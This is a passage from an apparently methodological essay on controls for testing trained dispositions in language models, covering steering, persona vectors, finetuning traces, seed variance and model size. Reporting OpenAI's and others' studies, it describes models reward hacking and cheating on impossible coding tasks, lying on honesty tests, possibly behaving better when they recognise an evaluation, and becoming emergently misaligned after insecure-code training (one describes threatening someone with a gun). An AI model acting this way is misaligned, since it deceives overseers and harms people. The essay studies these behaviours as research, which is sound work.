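Steering and removal test whether a direction affects behaviour, but any large change to the activations can affect behaviour, so the basic control is a change of the same size in a random direction. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with this control and compared three methods of removal. The first, from Elazar and colleagues, trains one probe after another and removes every direction the probes find. The second uses differences between group averages, as trait directions do. The third, LEACE, is mathematically proven to remove everything a linear probe could read about a property, and it performed about as well as the second. The table leaves out LEACE and gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before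 removal.

| Information removed | Successive probes | Random control | Group averages | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With successive probes, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases. In those two cases, the method had applied at least 765 projections to BERT's 768-dimensional activations, so little information of any kind was left. The method based on averages needed at most 45 projections and passed the random-removal control every time.

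A random direction can also be too weak a control because later layers may barely respond to it, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their control is the difference between two of the model's activations on ordinary text, which is more likely to affect later layers.

Matching a control edit to the size of the original change also takes care. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied which number Qwen3-4B picks when asked for one between 1 and 30. They found a neuron that shifted the choice toward or away from 17, and compared it with a control neuron edited to change the activations by the same amount. The control had about a tenth of the effect, but it still moved the choice in the predicted direction in 20 of 36 trials. A researcher who reported only the direction of the change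 would have overstated how special the original neuron was, or missed how large its effect was.

Random controls don't reveal whether a direction is specific to one trait. For that, researchers measure its effect on other traits. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) did this with five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, tool use and deference to the user. It divides a vector's effect on its own trait by its largest effect on any other:

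$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|d_{\text{target}}|}{\max |d_{\text{other}}|},$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. None of the five vectors scored above 1. The autonomy vector raised autonomy by 0.94 and tool use by 1.00, and all five mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential. They did differ in detail. With the tool-use vector, 88% of the agent's tool calls were web searches, whereas with the autonomy vector, 48% ran code. Still, anyone who had tested each vector only on its own trait would have counted five separate dispositions where there was mostly one.

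A direction computed from brief and long answers could similarly be partly a confidence direction. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that steering a model toward confidence partway through its reasoning shortened the response by 1,323 tokens on average in one setting, while steering away from confidence lengthened it by 2,511. A researcher could test for this overlap by checking whether steering toward brevity with the direction also makes the model express more certainty or recheck its work less often.

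The remaining control checks whether steering has damaged the model's output in general. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering suppressed unwanted traits to below 6% while keeping coherence above 89%, except in a Llama model steered away from hallucination (making up facts). That model's coherence fell to 40%, so any drop in its false claims could reflect text that no longer makes sense.

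Length measurements are especially vulnerable to this, because a broken model may repeat itself until it reaches the output limit. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), weak steering lengthened or shortened reasoning while changing accuracy by about 1%, but under strong steering the extra length came from the model repeating itself. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports the median length of successful outputs separately from the failure rate. Both figures are necessary because if steering made the model fail on hard problems, the successful outputs would be mostly short answers to easy ones.

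### Evidence for trait directions

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes experiments on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a trait's vector to a model's activations produced the behaviour. The vector could also predict behaviour, because when a system prompt led the model to show the trait, the projection of its activations onto the vector rose before it began its answer.

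The experiments most relevant to trained dispositions tested the effects of training data. The researchers used the vectors to estimate how much training on each sample from a large set of real conversations would strengthen a trait. Models trained on the highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the lowest-scoring samples usually showed less. The pattern held even after an LLM filtered out samples that openly displayed the trait. This is better evidence than steering alone because it links the direction to lasting changes in the weights, and does so with data that nobody wrote to instil the trait.

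The researchers also used the vector to steer models toward a bad trait while training them on data that would normally instil it. The models acquired less of the trait because the vector already supplied it, so less change to the weights was needed in that direction. Their MMLU scores fell little or not at all. Steering against the trait after training also reduced it but lowered general ability.

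This doesn't mean that training creates the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and early vectors could still steer the fully post-trained model. The directions did change, though, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. A second model gave broadly similar results.

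Finding a brevity direction in a trained model is therefore no evidence that training made the model brief, since the starting model may have the same direction. A better measure is how far training moved the activations along it. With a matched control, that is

$$D = (\bar{h}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{h}_{\text{control}})\cdot\hat{v},$$

where both averages come from the same prompts and $\hat{v}$ comes from the starting model. The end of the prompt is a good place to measure, because the models haven't yet written answers of different lengths. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that directions controlling the length of reasoning are already active at that point.

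This measurement could help distinguish suppressed dispositions from erased ones. Suppose training gives a $D$ of 3.0 and makes answers 40% shorter. After further training, the answers are as long as the control's, but $D$ is still 2.1. Something from the earlier training evidently remains in the model, even though it no longer affects length. If steering along $\hat{v}$ still shortened the answers, the direction would also still be connected to the behaviour.

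A $D$ of zero would be harder to interpret, because further training might have moved the trait to another direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that a direction can exist even when the standard method fails to extract it. The researchers recovered one such direction by using the vector from a related fine-tuned model. They did not determine whether their overall map of traits survives fine-tuning.

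Steering also can't establish where a tendency came from. Huang and Liu changed the number a model chose and followed the effect through later layers, but they stress that this doesn't explain how the model came to prefer 17. Explaining that requires comparing models with different training.

### The same trait under another persona

Researchers usually compute trait directions while a model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* computed them again after prompting models to adopt other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, in ways that were consistent across traits. These changes also corresponded to differences in how steering affected behaviour and how well probes worked. Developers most need a warning when a model has moved furthest from the default assistant, but a probe built on that persona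 may therefore be least reliable then.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a single direction that tracks the preferences of whichever persona is active. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and gave each task a score that best explained the choices. They then trained a linear probe on the default assistant's activations. Its predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores, or 0.83 for tasks on subjects absent from its training.

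The direction affected the model's choices. Adding it to the activations for one task's description and subtracting it from the other's made the model choose the first task about 99% of the time, with a change equal to 6% of the average activation size. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%, and a random direction of equal size had no effect.

The researchers then prompted the model to adopt an evil persona. On average, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them for the evil persona. A probe trained on another model's representation of the same text did not show this reversal, so the change is unlikely to come only from the words in the conversation. Steering along the direction in open-ended conversations made the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian. It also changed the default assistant's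 behaviour, but did not make it measurably more evil.

The direction therefore seems to represent something like "what the current persona favours" rather than a fixed set of values. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a similar result for truth, in which the direction that separates true from false claims also depends on the persona. If a developer found such a values direction in a well-behaved assistant and strengthened it, the model could behave worse under a hostile persona.

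It is unclear how general the finding is. Gilg and colleagues could also predict choices in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, but steering did not control those choices in the same way. When they gave that model a sadistic persona by fine-tuning instead of prompting, a probe trained on the default assistant was almost useless for predicting the persona's preferences, as was a probe trained on the persona for predicting the assistant's. Fine-tuned personas may therefore change internal representations more than prompted ones do, although the difference could also come from the model's size or design.

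A useful test for a disposition towards brevity would compute its direction in the activations separately under several personas, such as a patient tutor and a busy editor. If one direction shortens answers under all of them, the disposition probably doesn't depend on the default assistant persona. If each persona needs its own direction, we can infer little about the others from a measurement taken under the default assistant.

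### Traces of narrow training

Training on narrow data can make internal evidence look stronger than it would after ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 model organisms, made by training seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on material such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each model organism and its starting model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

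Converting that difference into words produced terms related to the training data, and steering the model with it produced text that resembled the data. An AI agent given this information identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of the organisms, using at most five test prompts. Without the information, the agent did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation along the difference with the starting model's value. Predictions of the training data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of unrelated text improved in two of them, as expected if the difference were an unhelpful constant bias.

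Mixing in ordinary web text greatly weakened the traces. Even one piece of web text for every ten training documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one small Llama model, however, the mixture also weakened the false facts that training was meant to implant. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims, left little or no detectable trace.

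A method that finds planted behaviours in narrowly trained models may therefore fail on dispositions acquired in ordinary post-training. Most of the planted behaviours in the previous section also came from fairly narrow training, so Gemma's distress, which nobody planted, is a particularly valuable test case. This problem is less of a concern for Slocum and colleagues' probe results on implanted facts, because they trained on equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages.

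If a model is trained to be brief only on mathematics, a large activation difference could mostly represent mathematics. Researchers could isolate brevity by training a matched control on long answers to the same questions and comparing the two models, which would cancel out the effect of mathematics. Training both models on varied subjects, mixed with unrelated text, would bring the test closer to how developers train the models people use.

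## How is the disposition separated from the effects of training in general?

Researchers separate a disposition from the effects of training in general by giving a second model the same training except for one change. In the fullest published example, OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and caution in 5% of its training, and the model did better than its control on 44 of 53 outside evaluations. Another model trained on the same conversations with a different reward showed no significant gain, so the reward probably caused the improvement. The evidence that this training also made good behaviour harder to remove is weaker, because one of the two tests lacked the right control. OpenAI also reports no repeat runs, and changing only the random seed can change a result considerably, as it has in other experiments.

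### What any training changes

Suppose a developer trains a model to be brief, and its average answer shrinks from 400 tokens to 280. A control that went through the same training without the length penalty ends at 330. The total change has two parts:

$$T - S = (T - C) + (C - S),$$

where $S$, $C$ and $T$ are the average lengths for the starting model, the control and the trained model. Here −120 = −50 + (−70). Comparing the model before and after training would credit the penalty with all 120 tokens, although 70 of them would have gone anyway.

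Training often has unintended effects, including changes in answer length, tone, refusals and general ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments with eight open models and 13 datasets. All eight models gave less coherent answers after fine-tuning, and some became less capable.

These side effects can be mistaken for effects of what the training was meant to teach. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. One version lied more afterwards on MASK, a test of honesty. Reinforcement learning on ordinary bug fixing, which was not designed to reward cheating, also increased lying, so the first increase may not have come from learning to cheat.

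Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, faced the same problem when they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Even training on secure code made behaviour somewhat worse, so they fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and counted only the difference between them. For a prompt beginning "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Both versions had the same amount of training on code, so that training alone can't explain the difference.

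### Replacing 5% of the training

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could produce good behaviour well beyond the situations in the training data. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, planning for what could go wrong and applying the same standards to everyone. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

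Two models were trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline, which served as the control, trained entirely on OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning data. The trait model trained on 95% standard data and 5% trait conversations, in which it was rewarded for showing the traits. The amount of reinforcement learning therefore can't explain a difference between the two.

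On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. This shows that the training worked on tests resembling the training data. The 53 other evaluations are more informative because they were built independently of that data. They covered deception, scheming, safety, health advice and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The trait model did better than the baseline on 44 of them and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and three losses were significant.

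The correction was the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. The procedure is meant to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below $q$, usually 5%. It is more lenient than Holm's correction, which is meant to prevent even one false positive.

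The trait model might have improved on medical evaluations just because some of its extra conversations were about medicine. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model with no health or science conversations in its 5%, and its gains on health and mental-health evaluations were similar to the trait model's. They also trained a model with only health conversations in its 5%. It did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Both models are reward-matched, because their training kept the same kind of reward and changed the subject of the conversations.

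A data-matched control kept the full set of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the trait. On ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, whereas training with the trait reward significantly improved seven.

| Model compared with the baseline | Contents of the 5% | Result | What the result counts against |
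|---|---|---|---|
| Trait model | All twelve fields, trait reward | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations | More reinforcement learning of any kind would have had the same effect |
| No-health version | No health or science, trait reward | Similar gains on health evaluations | The health gains came from practice with medical questions |
| Health-only version | Only health, trait reward | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health | Gains appear only in the subjects used in training |
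| Helpfulness control | All twelve fields, helpfulness reward | No significant gain on ten evaluations | The conversations alone caused the gains |

The helpfulness reward produced no significant gain. The corrected p-values were all at least 0.75, so there is little sign of an effect, though this doesn't prove there was none. The trait reward may also have been more detailed, because each trait conversation had its own criteria, whereas a general helpfulness reward presumably applied the same standard to every conversation. More detailed feedback might teach a model more, regardless of its subject. A control with equally detailed criteria for something unrelated, such as clear prose, would test this.

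A developer could use the same controls to test a trained disposition towards brevity. Varied requests with a length penalty would make up 5% of the trained model's data, and the data-matched control would get the same requests without the penalty. A third version would leave out letters and summaries, and a fourth would use only letters and summaries for its 5%.

### Refusals, test-taking and ability

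A model can seem safer just because it refuses more often. The trait model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that both had answered. The trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gain was about 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measure the trained traits, but only about 0.06 on the other thirteen. On tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning, the difference was close to zero (+0.002 and −0.003). Refusals therefore don't explain the whole improvement, but they may explain more of it on tests of other behaviour than the overall average suggests.

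Leaving out refused prompts also changes what the comparison measures, because the trait model's refusals partly determine which prompts remain. The remaining prompts are probably less risky than the ones it refused. A fairer test would keep every prompt and score each refusal by whether it was appropriate.

Alternatively, the trait model may have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, so their prompts should look less like tests. The trait model did better on 14 of them, with an average gain of 3.6 points. On the other 37 evaluations, the average gain works out at about 11.5 points. We would expect a smaller gain on real prompts if the model behaved better when it recognised a test, but also if real prompts gave a model fewer opportunities to misbehave. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that awareness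 of being evaluated may have contributed.

The trait training did not seem to reduce ability. Scores rose by 4.7 points on GPQA, which tests science questions, and by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Gains in competition mathematics and instruction-following were not significant.

These gains are reassuring, but they need an explanation. The software score rose from 23.4% to 30.5% when trait conversations replaced 5% of the training data, although the conversations weren't meant to teach software engineering. Perhaps rewarding honesty and caution makes a model work more carefully. In that case, some of the improvement on alignment evaluations could come from greater ability, especially where the evaluation checks facts. Alternatively, the trait run may have gone better than the baseline run by chance.

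Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the trait model was merely better at hiding misconduct. In three evaluations, a second model read the trait model's reasoning and detected misbehaviour at least as well as it did with the baseline. In the evaluation that used impossible coding tasks, the rate of misconduct barely changed, from 49.7% to 47.3%. Yet in the comparison that excluded refusals, the score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.145 to 0.364. The size of the improvement evidently depends on how the test is set up and scored.

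The study doesn't report whether the trait model's answers became longer or shorter. One of the fifteen trained traits was "dense usefulness" (fitting a lot of practical value into a tight length), so the training could well have changed answer length. If it did, part of the gain could come from how the graders respond to length. Comparing answers of similar length would help separate that part from the rest of the gain. As with refusals, though, the training may affect which answers are left to compare.

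### Is the trained behaviour harder to remove?

To test resistance to prompts, Jagadeesh and colleagues placed a persona before each conversation. One harmful persona gave inaccurate and overconfident medical guidance, and another encouraged unacceptable answers about mental health. A third persona gave careful medical guidance. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations.

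| Persona | Baseline | Trait model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Harmful medical | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
| Harmful mental health | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 |
| Helpful medical | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait model's by 0.119. The difference between these drops has a 95% confidence interval of 0.052 to 0.212. The helpful persona raised the two scores by almost the same amount, 0.088 and 0.093.

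The effect of training is over three times as large under the harmful medical persona as without it, using the same four-cell comparison as for contrary instructions. The trait model's response to the helpful persona suggests that this isn't just poor instruction-following, but not conclusively, because training had already rewarded the behaviour that persona requires. The persona test also compared the trait model only with the baseline. Adding the helpfulness control would show whether the resistance came from the trait reward or from the conversations.

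The second test used further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in the model without reinforcement learning | Fall in the trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

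Both models became much worse at giving health advice, so the trait model did learn from the harmful examples. But its scores on the three broader evaluations fell by 0.26 less on average than the other model's.

The comparison model in this test was the model before any reinforcement learning, not the compute-matched baseline. The difference between the two columns therefore combines the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning and the trait conversations, like $T - S$ in the formula above, and ordinary reinforcement learning could account for all of it. The paper acknowledges this, and Jagadeesh and colleagues repeat in a blog post that further work must separate the two effects. Khursheed and colleagues, for example, misdescribe the result as a comparison with a compute-matched baseline.

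The missing comparison would take fairly little work, because the baseline already exists and researchers would only have to fine-tune it on the same medical advice. If its scores on the broader evaluations fell as little as the trait model's, the trait conversations would have added no measurable resistance. If its scores fell as far as those of the model without reinforcement learning, the resistance would have come from the trait conversations.

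An experiment by Khursheed and colleagues illustrates how a control can show that the obvious explanation for resistance is wrong. They trained models on a constitution of five rules, one of which was to avoid harm, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without that training. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

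A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly as one trained with it, so the slower change must have come largely from something else, perhaps the other rules or just the extra training. A control with the same amount of training on neutral documents would help distinguish these explanations.

The constitution training had a more lasting effect on behaviour that the later training didn't target. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on code, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on short writing tasks. OpenAI's fine-tuning test had a similar pattern, with large losses in health and smaller ones elsewhere. But gpt-oss-20b had received no constitution training or substitute for it, so the comparison with gpt-oss-20b also mixes the effect of the constitution with the effect of extra training.

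### Repeating the training

Training involves many random choices, such as the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model samples. A random seed determines these choices, so the same recipe produces a different model with each seed. The error bars in OpenAI's study indicate how much the scores might change with different test questions, but not how much they might change if OpenAI trained both models again.

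That second kind of variation can be large. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They trained three models with a reward for correct decisions only, and three with an added bonus when the decision depended on the model's reasoning. They measured how much the content of the reasoning influenced the decisions.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
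|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decisions and use of reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

All six results, including the negative one, were statistically significant when Mendi and Bent treated the test items as the sample. Yet a researcher with only one run of each kind could have found either reward better, or no difference, because the bonus comes out ahead in six of the nine possible pairs, the simpler reward in two, and one is a tie. The bonus is ahead on average, but the runs vary too much for confidence in the difference. Mendi and Bent conclude that a comparison of rewards should treat each training run, rather than each test item, as one observation.

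Suppose scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and the limited number of test questions adds an error of $\sigma_t$ to each run's score. If each condition has $n$ runs with separate sampling errors, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_t^2)}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma_r$ at 4 points and $\sigma_t$ at 1.5, one run of each kind gives a standard error of 6.0 points. Five runs of each kind would reduce it to 2.7, whereas even an unlimited number of test questions would reduce it only to 5.7. With one run each, a 9-point gain on a single evaluation could easily be due to chance. An average over many evaluations may be more stable, but only if chance differences between runs don't shift most of the scores in the same direction.

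Some measures vary more than others between runs of the same training recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for that figure was wide, from 2.3 to 27.7. Accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any tested change to the data or recipe. Reasoning length was much steadier, at 132 to 152 words, while the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

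A large effect of training on length may therefore need few repeat runs, but this isn't a general rule. In the grammar experiment discussed earlier, some runs without a length penalty ended up always using the shorter wording and others never using it. By contrast, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that accuracy on coding problems varied by only about half a point between three runs of a 32-billion-parameter model. The types of failure differed much more between training conditions than between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, accepts single runs for measurements such as speed, where the variation within one run can be used to bound the error. It advises against relying on a single run as evidence of a 2-point gain in accuracy.

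Schreiber and Goldstein trained their models with two seeds. Of 12 open models, two showed emergent misalignment with both seeds and three with only one. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was highly significant. The difference had the same sign with both seeds, but a researcher who used only one could have reported the wrong conclusion.

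OpenAI's other controls partly compensate for the lack of repeat runs. The study trained three models with the trait reward (the full, no-health and health-only versions), and all three did better than the baseline. The helpfulness control scored close to the baseline, which makes it less likely that an unusually poor baseline produced all these gains. The general finding is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, though the size of the gain on any single evaluation is much less certain.

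But five runs are too few to settle the question, even if researchers tested all five models on the same evaluations. If the rewards made no difference and the runs varied independently, all three trait-reward models would rank above both controls by chance one time in ten. With four runs of each kind, that probability would fall to one in 70. Repeat runs would also show whether the trait training caused the unexpected gain in software engineering.

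Repeating only the last stage of training would miss variation from earlier stages. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined 43 pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds each and found that the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in how well fine-tuning generalised. Running hundreds of combinations is impractical for large models, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even repeating fine-tuning with several seeds is rare because of the cost. All of OpenAI's runs began from the same model, so repeating them would not show whether the trait reward works as well in another.

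OpenAI also tested its own models, partly with internal evaluations and user data, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat the study exactly. The company has an interest in showing that its training makes models safer, although the paper reports the higher refusal rates and the limits of the fine-tuning test. An outside group could apply the same controls to an open model, with several seeds for each. That would test the result on a different starting model, with evaluators who have no stake in OpenAI's methods.

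## How is the disposition separated from model size?

Researchers separate a disposition from model size by giving models of several sizes the same training, with a matched control at each size, and comparing the effects. Without those controls, differences in default response length, learning rate or earlier training can look like a stronger or weaker disposition in the larger model. Larger models responded more to training in several experiments, but few of these varied only size, and some results suggest that larger models respond less. There is too little evidence to predict how size affects a model's response to brevity training.

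### How size misleads

Models of different sizes may write answers of different lengths before anyone trains them to be brief. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 benchmark problems. On 115 of these problems, models with at most 10 billion parameters did better than models with about 70 billion or more. The larger models' answers to those problems averaged 202 tokens and the smaller models' averaged 127. But Hakim chose these problems because the larger models did badly on them, so the difference in length may not hold for other questions. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how capable a model seems and how much it writes when a short answer would do.

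An instruction to be brief can also affect large and small models differently. When Hakim told seven models to be brief on the 115 problems, accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points for the four larger models and fell by 3.1 for the three smaller ones. Hakim concludes that excess length had caused the larger models' errors, but part of the gain probably comes from how Hakim selected the problems. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the usual prompt would tend to reproduce their original errors, whereas almost any new wording would give the larger models another chance to answer correctly. Rewording the prompt without asking for brevity would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

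A test can also be too easy for the larger model. All the models solved 17.3% of Hakim's problems and none solved 9.8%, so more than a quarter of the test could not distinguish between them. Suppose training raises a small model's accuracy from 60% to 75% and a large model's from 96% to 98%. The gains are 15 points and 2 points, but in log-odds they are almost equal (0.69 and 0.71). The large model had only 4 points left to gain, so the percentages alone don't show that it learned less.

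Learning rate can also be confused with size, because developers usually train larger models with lower rates. Using one rate for every size can create an apparent effect of size, and so can choosing a rate to suit each size. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at the default rate and again at 3% of it. At the lower rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, but the misalignment gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. If two models of different sizes had produced those gaps, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference to size. Trying several learning rates at each size reduces this risk.

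Models from one family often differ in more than size. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, while the other models in its experiments were trained by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning. *ReEfBench* (2026) similarly lists supervised fine-tuning for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and both methods for the 32-billion one. Comparing the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models therefore also means comparing training methods. This matters when the disposition is brevity, because reinforcement learning can change answer length on its own.

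### Comparing effects across sizes

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion about size. In an invented example, a developer trains a small and a large model with a length penalty, and a matched control at each size without it. The first three rows give average answer lengths in tokens.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 400 | 300 |
| Matched control | 360 | 200 |
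| Trained model | 240 | 160 |
| Trained model ÷ starting model | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Trained model ÷ matched control | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The large model's answers shortened more than the small model's relative to the starting models, but less relative to the controls. Ordinary training alone cut the large model's answers by a third and the small model's by only a tenth, so the penalty itself had a greater proportional effect on the small model.

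Log ratios make this easier to calculate. For each size, let $T$ be the average length for the trained model and $C$ the average for its control. The effect of the penalty and the difference between sizes are

$$e = \ln\frac{T}{C}, \qquad \Delta = e_{\text{large}} - e_{\text{small}}.$$

Here $e$ is −0.41 for the small model and −0.22 for the large one, so $\Delta$ is +0.18. A positive $\Delta$ means that the penalty shortened the large model's answers less. Using the starting models instead of the controls would give −0.12, which has the opposite sign. On a log scale, a cut from 400 tokens to 200 counts the same as a cut from 200 to 100. The previous section's division of the total change into two parts also works for log ratios:

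$$\ln\frac{T}{S} = \ln\frac{T}{C} + \ln\frac{C}{S},$$

where $S$ is the average for the starting model. In the large model, ordinary training accounts for nearly two thirds of the total shortening on this scale. In the small model, it accounts for about a fifth.

Even the comparison with controls doesn't prove that the small model acquired a stronger disposition, because a complete answer has a minimum length. Suppose that minimum is 120 tokens. The small control's answers are then 240 tokens longer than necessary and the large control's are 80 tokens longer, and the penalty removed exactly half of this excess at each size. Researchers rarely know the minimum length, but they can estimate it by asking each model for its shortest complete answer.

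The comparison needs accuracy figures too, because one model may have shortened its answers more only by leaving out necessary work. A more able model may also need fewer written steps, so the same length limit can reduce accuracy at one size but not at another. A fairer comparison would try several penalty weights at each size and record how much each model can shorten its answers before accuracy drops by, say, one point.

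The value of $\Delta$ also depends on four trained models, each of which could have turned out differently with another random seed. If the log of average length varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and each of the four has $n$ runs, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \frac{2\sigma_r}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $\sigma_r$ is 0.1, or roughly 10% of the length, one run of each gives a standard error of 0.20, which is larger than the 0.18 difference in the example. Ten runs of each would reduce the standard error to 0.06. Establishing a trend also requires more than two sizes, since any two models may differ for reasons unrelated to size.

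### Suites of models that share their data

The cleanest way to study the effect of size is to train a series of models for that purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order. They released 154 checkpoints of each model, so other researchers can compare sizes at any stage of training or repeat part of the training with one change.

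Biderman and colleagues tested how pretraining data affects gender bias in models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7%) before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining data, and resumed training. The original run at each size served as a matched control because it was trained on the same text with the original pronouns.

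On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations with stereotyped pronouns, the changed data reduced stereotyped choices at every size. The largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite. On a second test, bias also fell most clearly in the larger models. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn such patterns more strongly. The larger fall could also reflect these models' higher initial bias, and repeat runs would help rule out chance. Still, this design isolates the effect of one training change at each size better than most later studies do.

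Even the Pythia models differ in more than size. The learning rate is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. All the models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the largest had 25 tokens per parameter and the smallest had over 4,000. A model's size also depends on which parameters are counted. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out those that convert tokens to and from activations, which would reduce the "70-million" model to 19 million.

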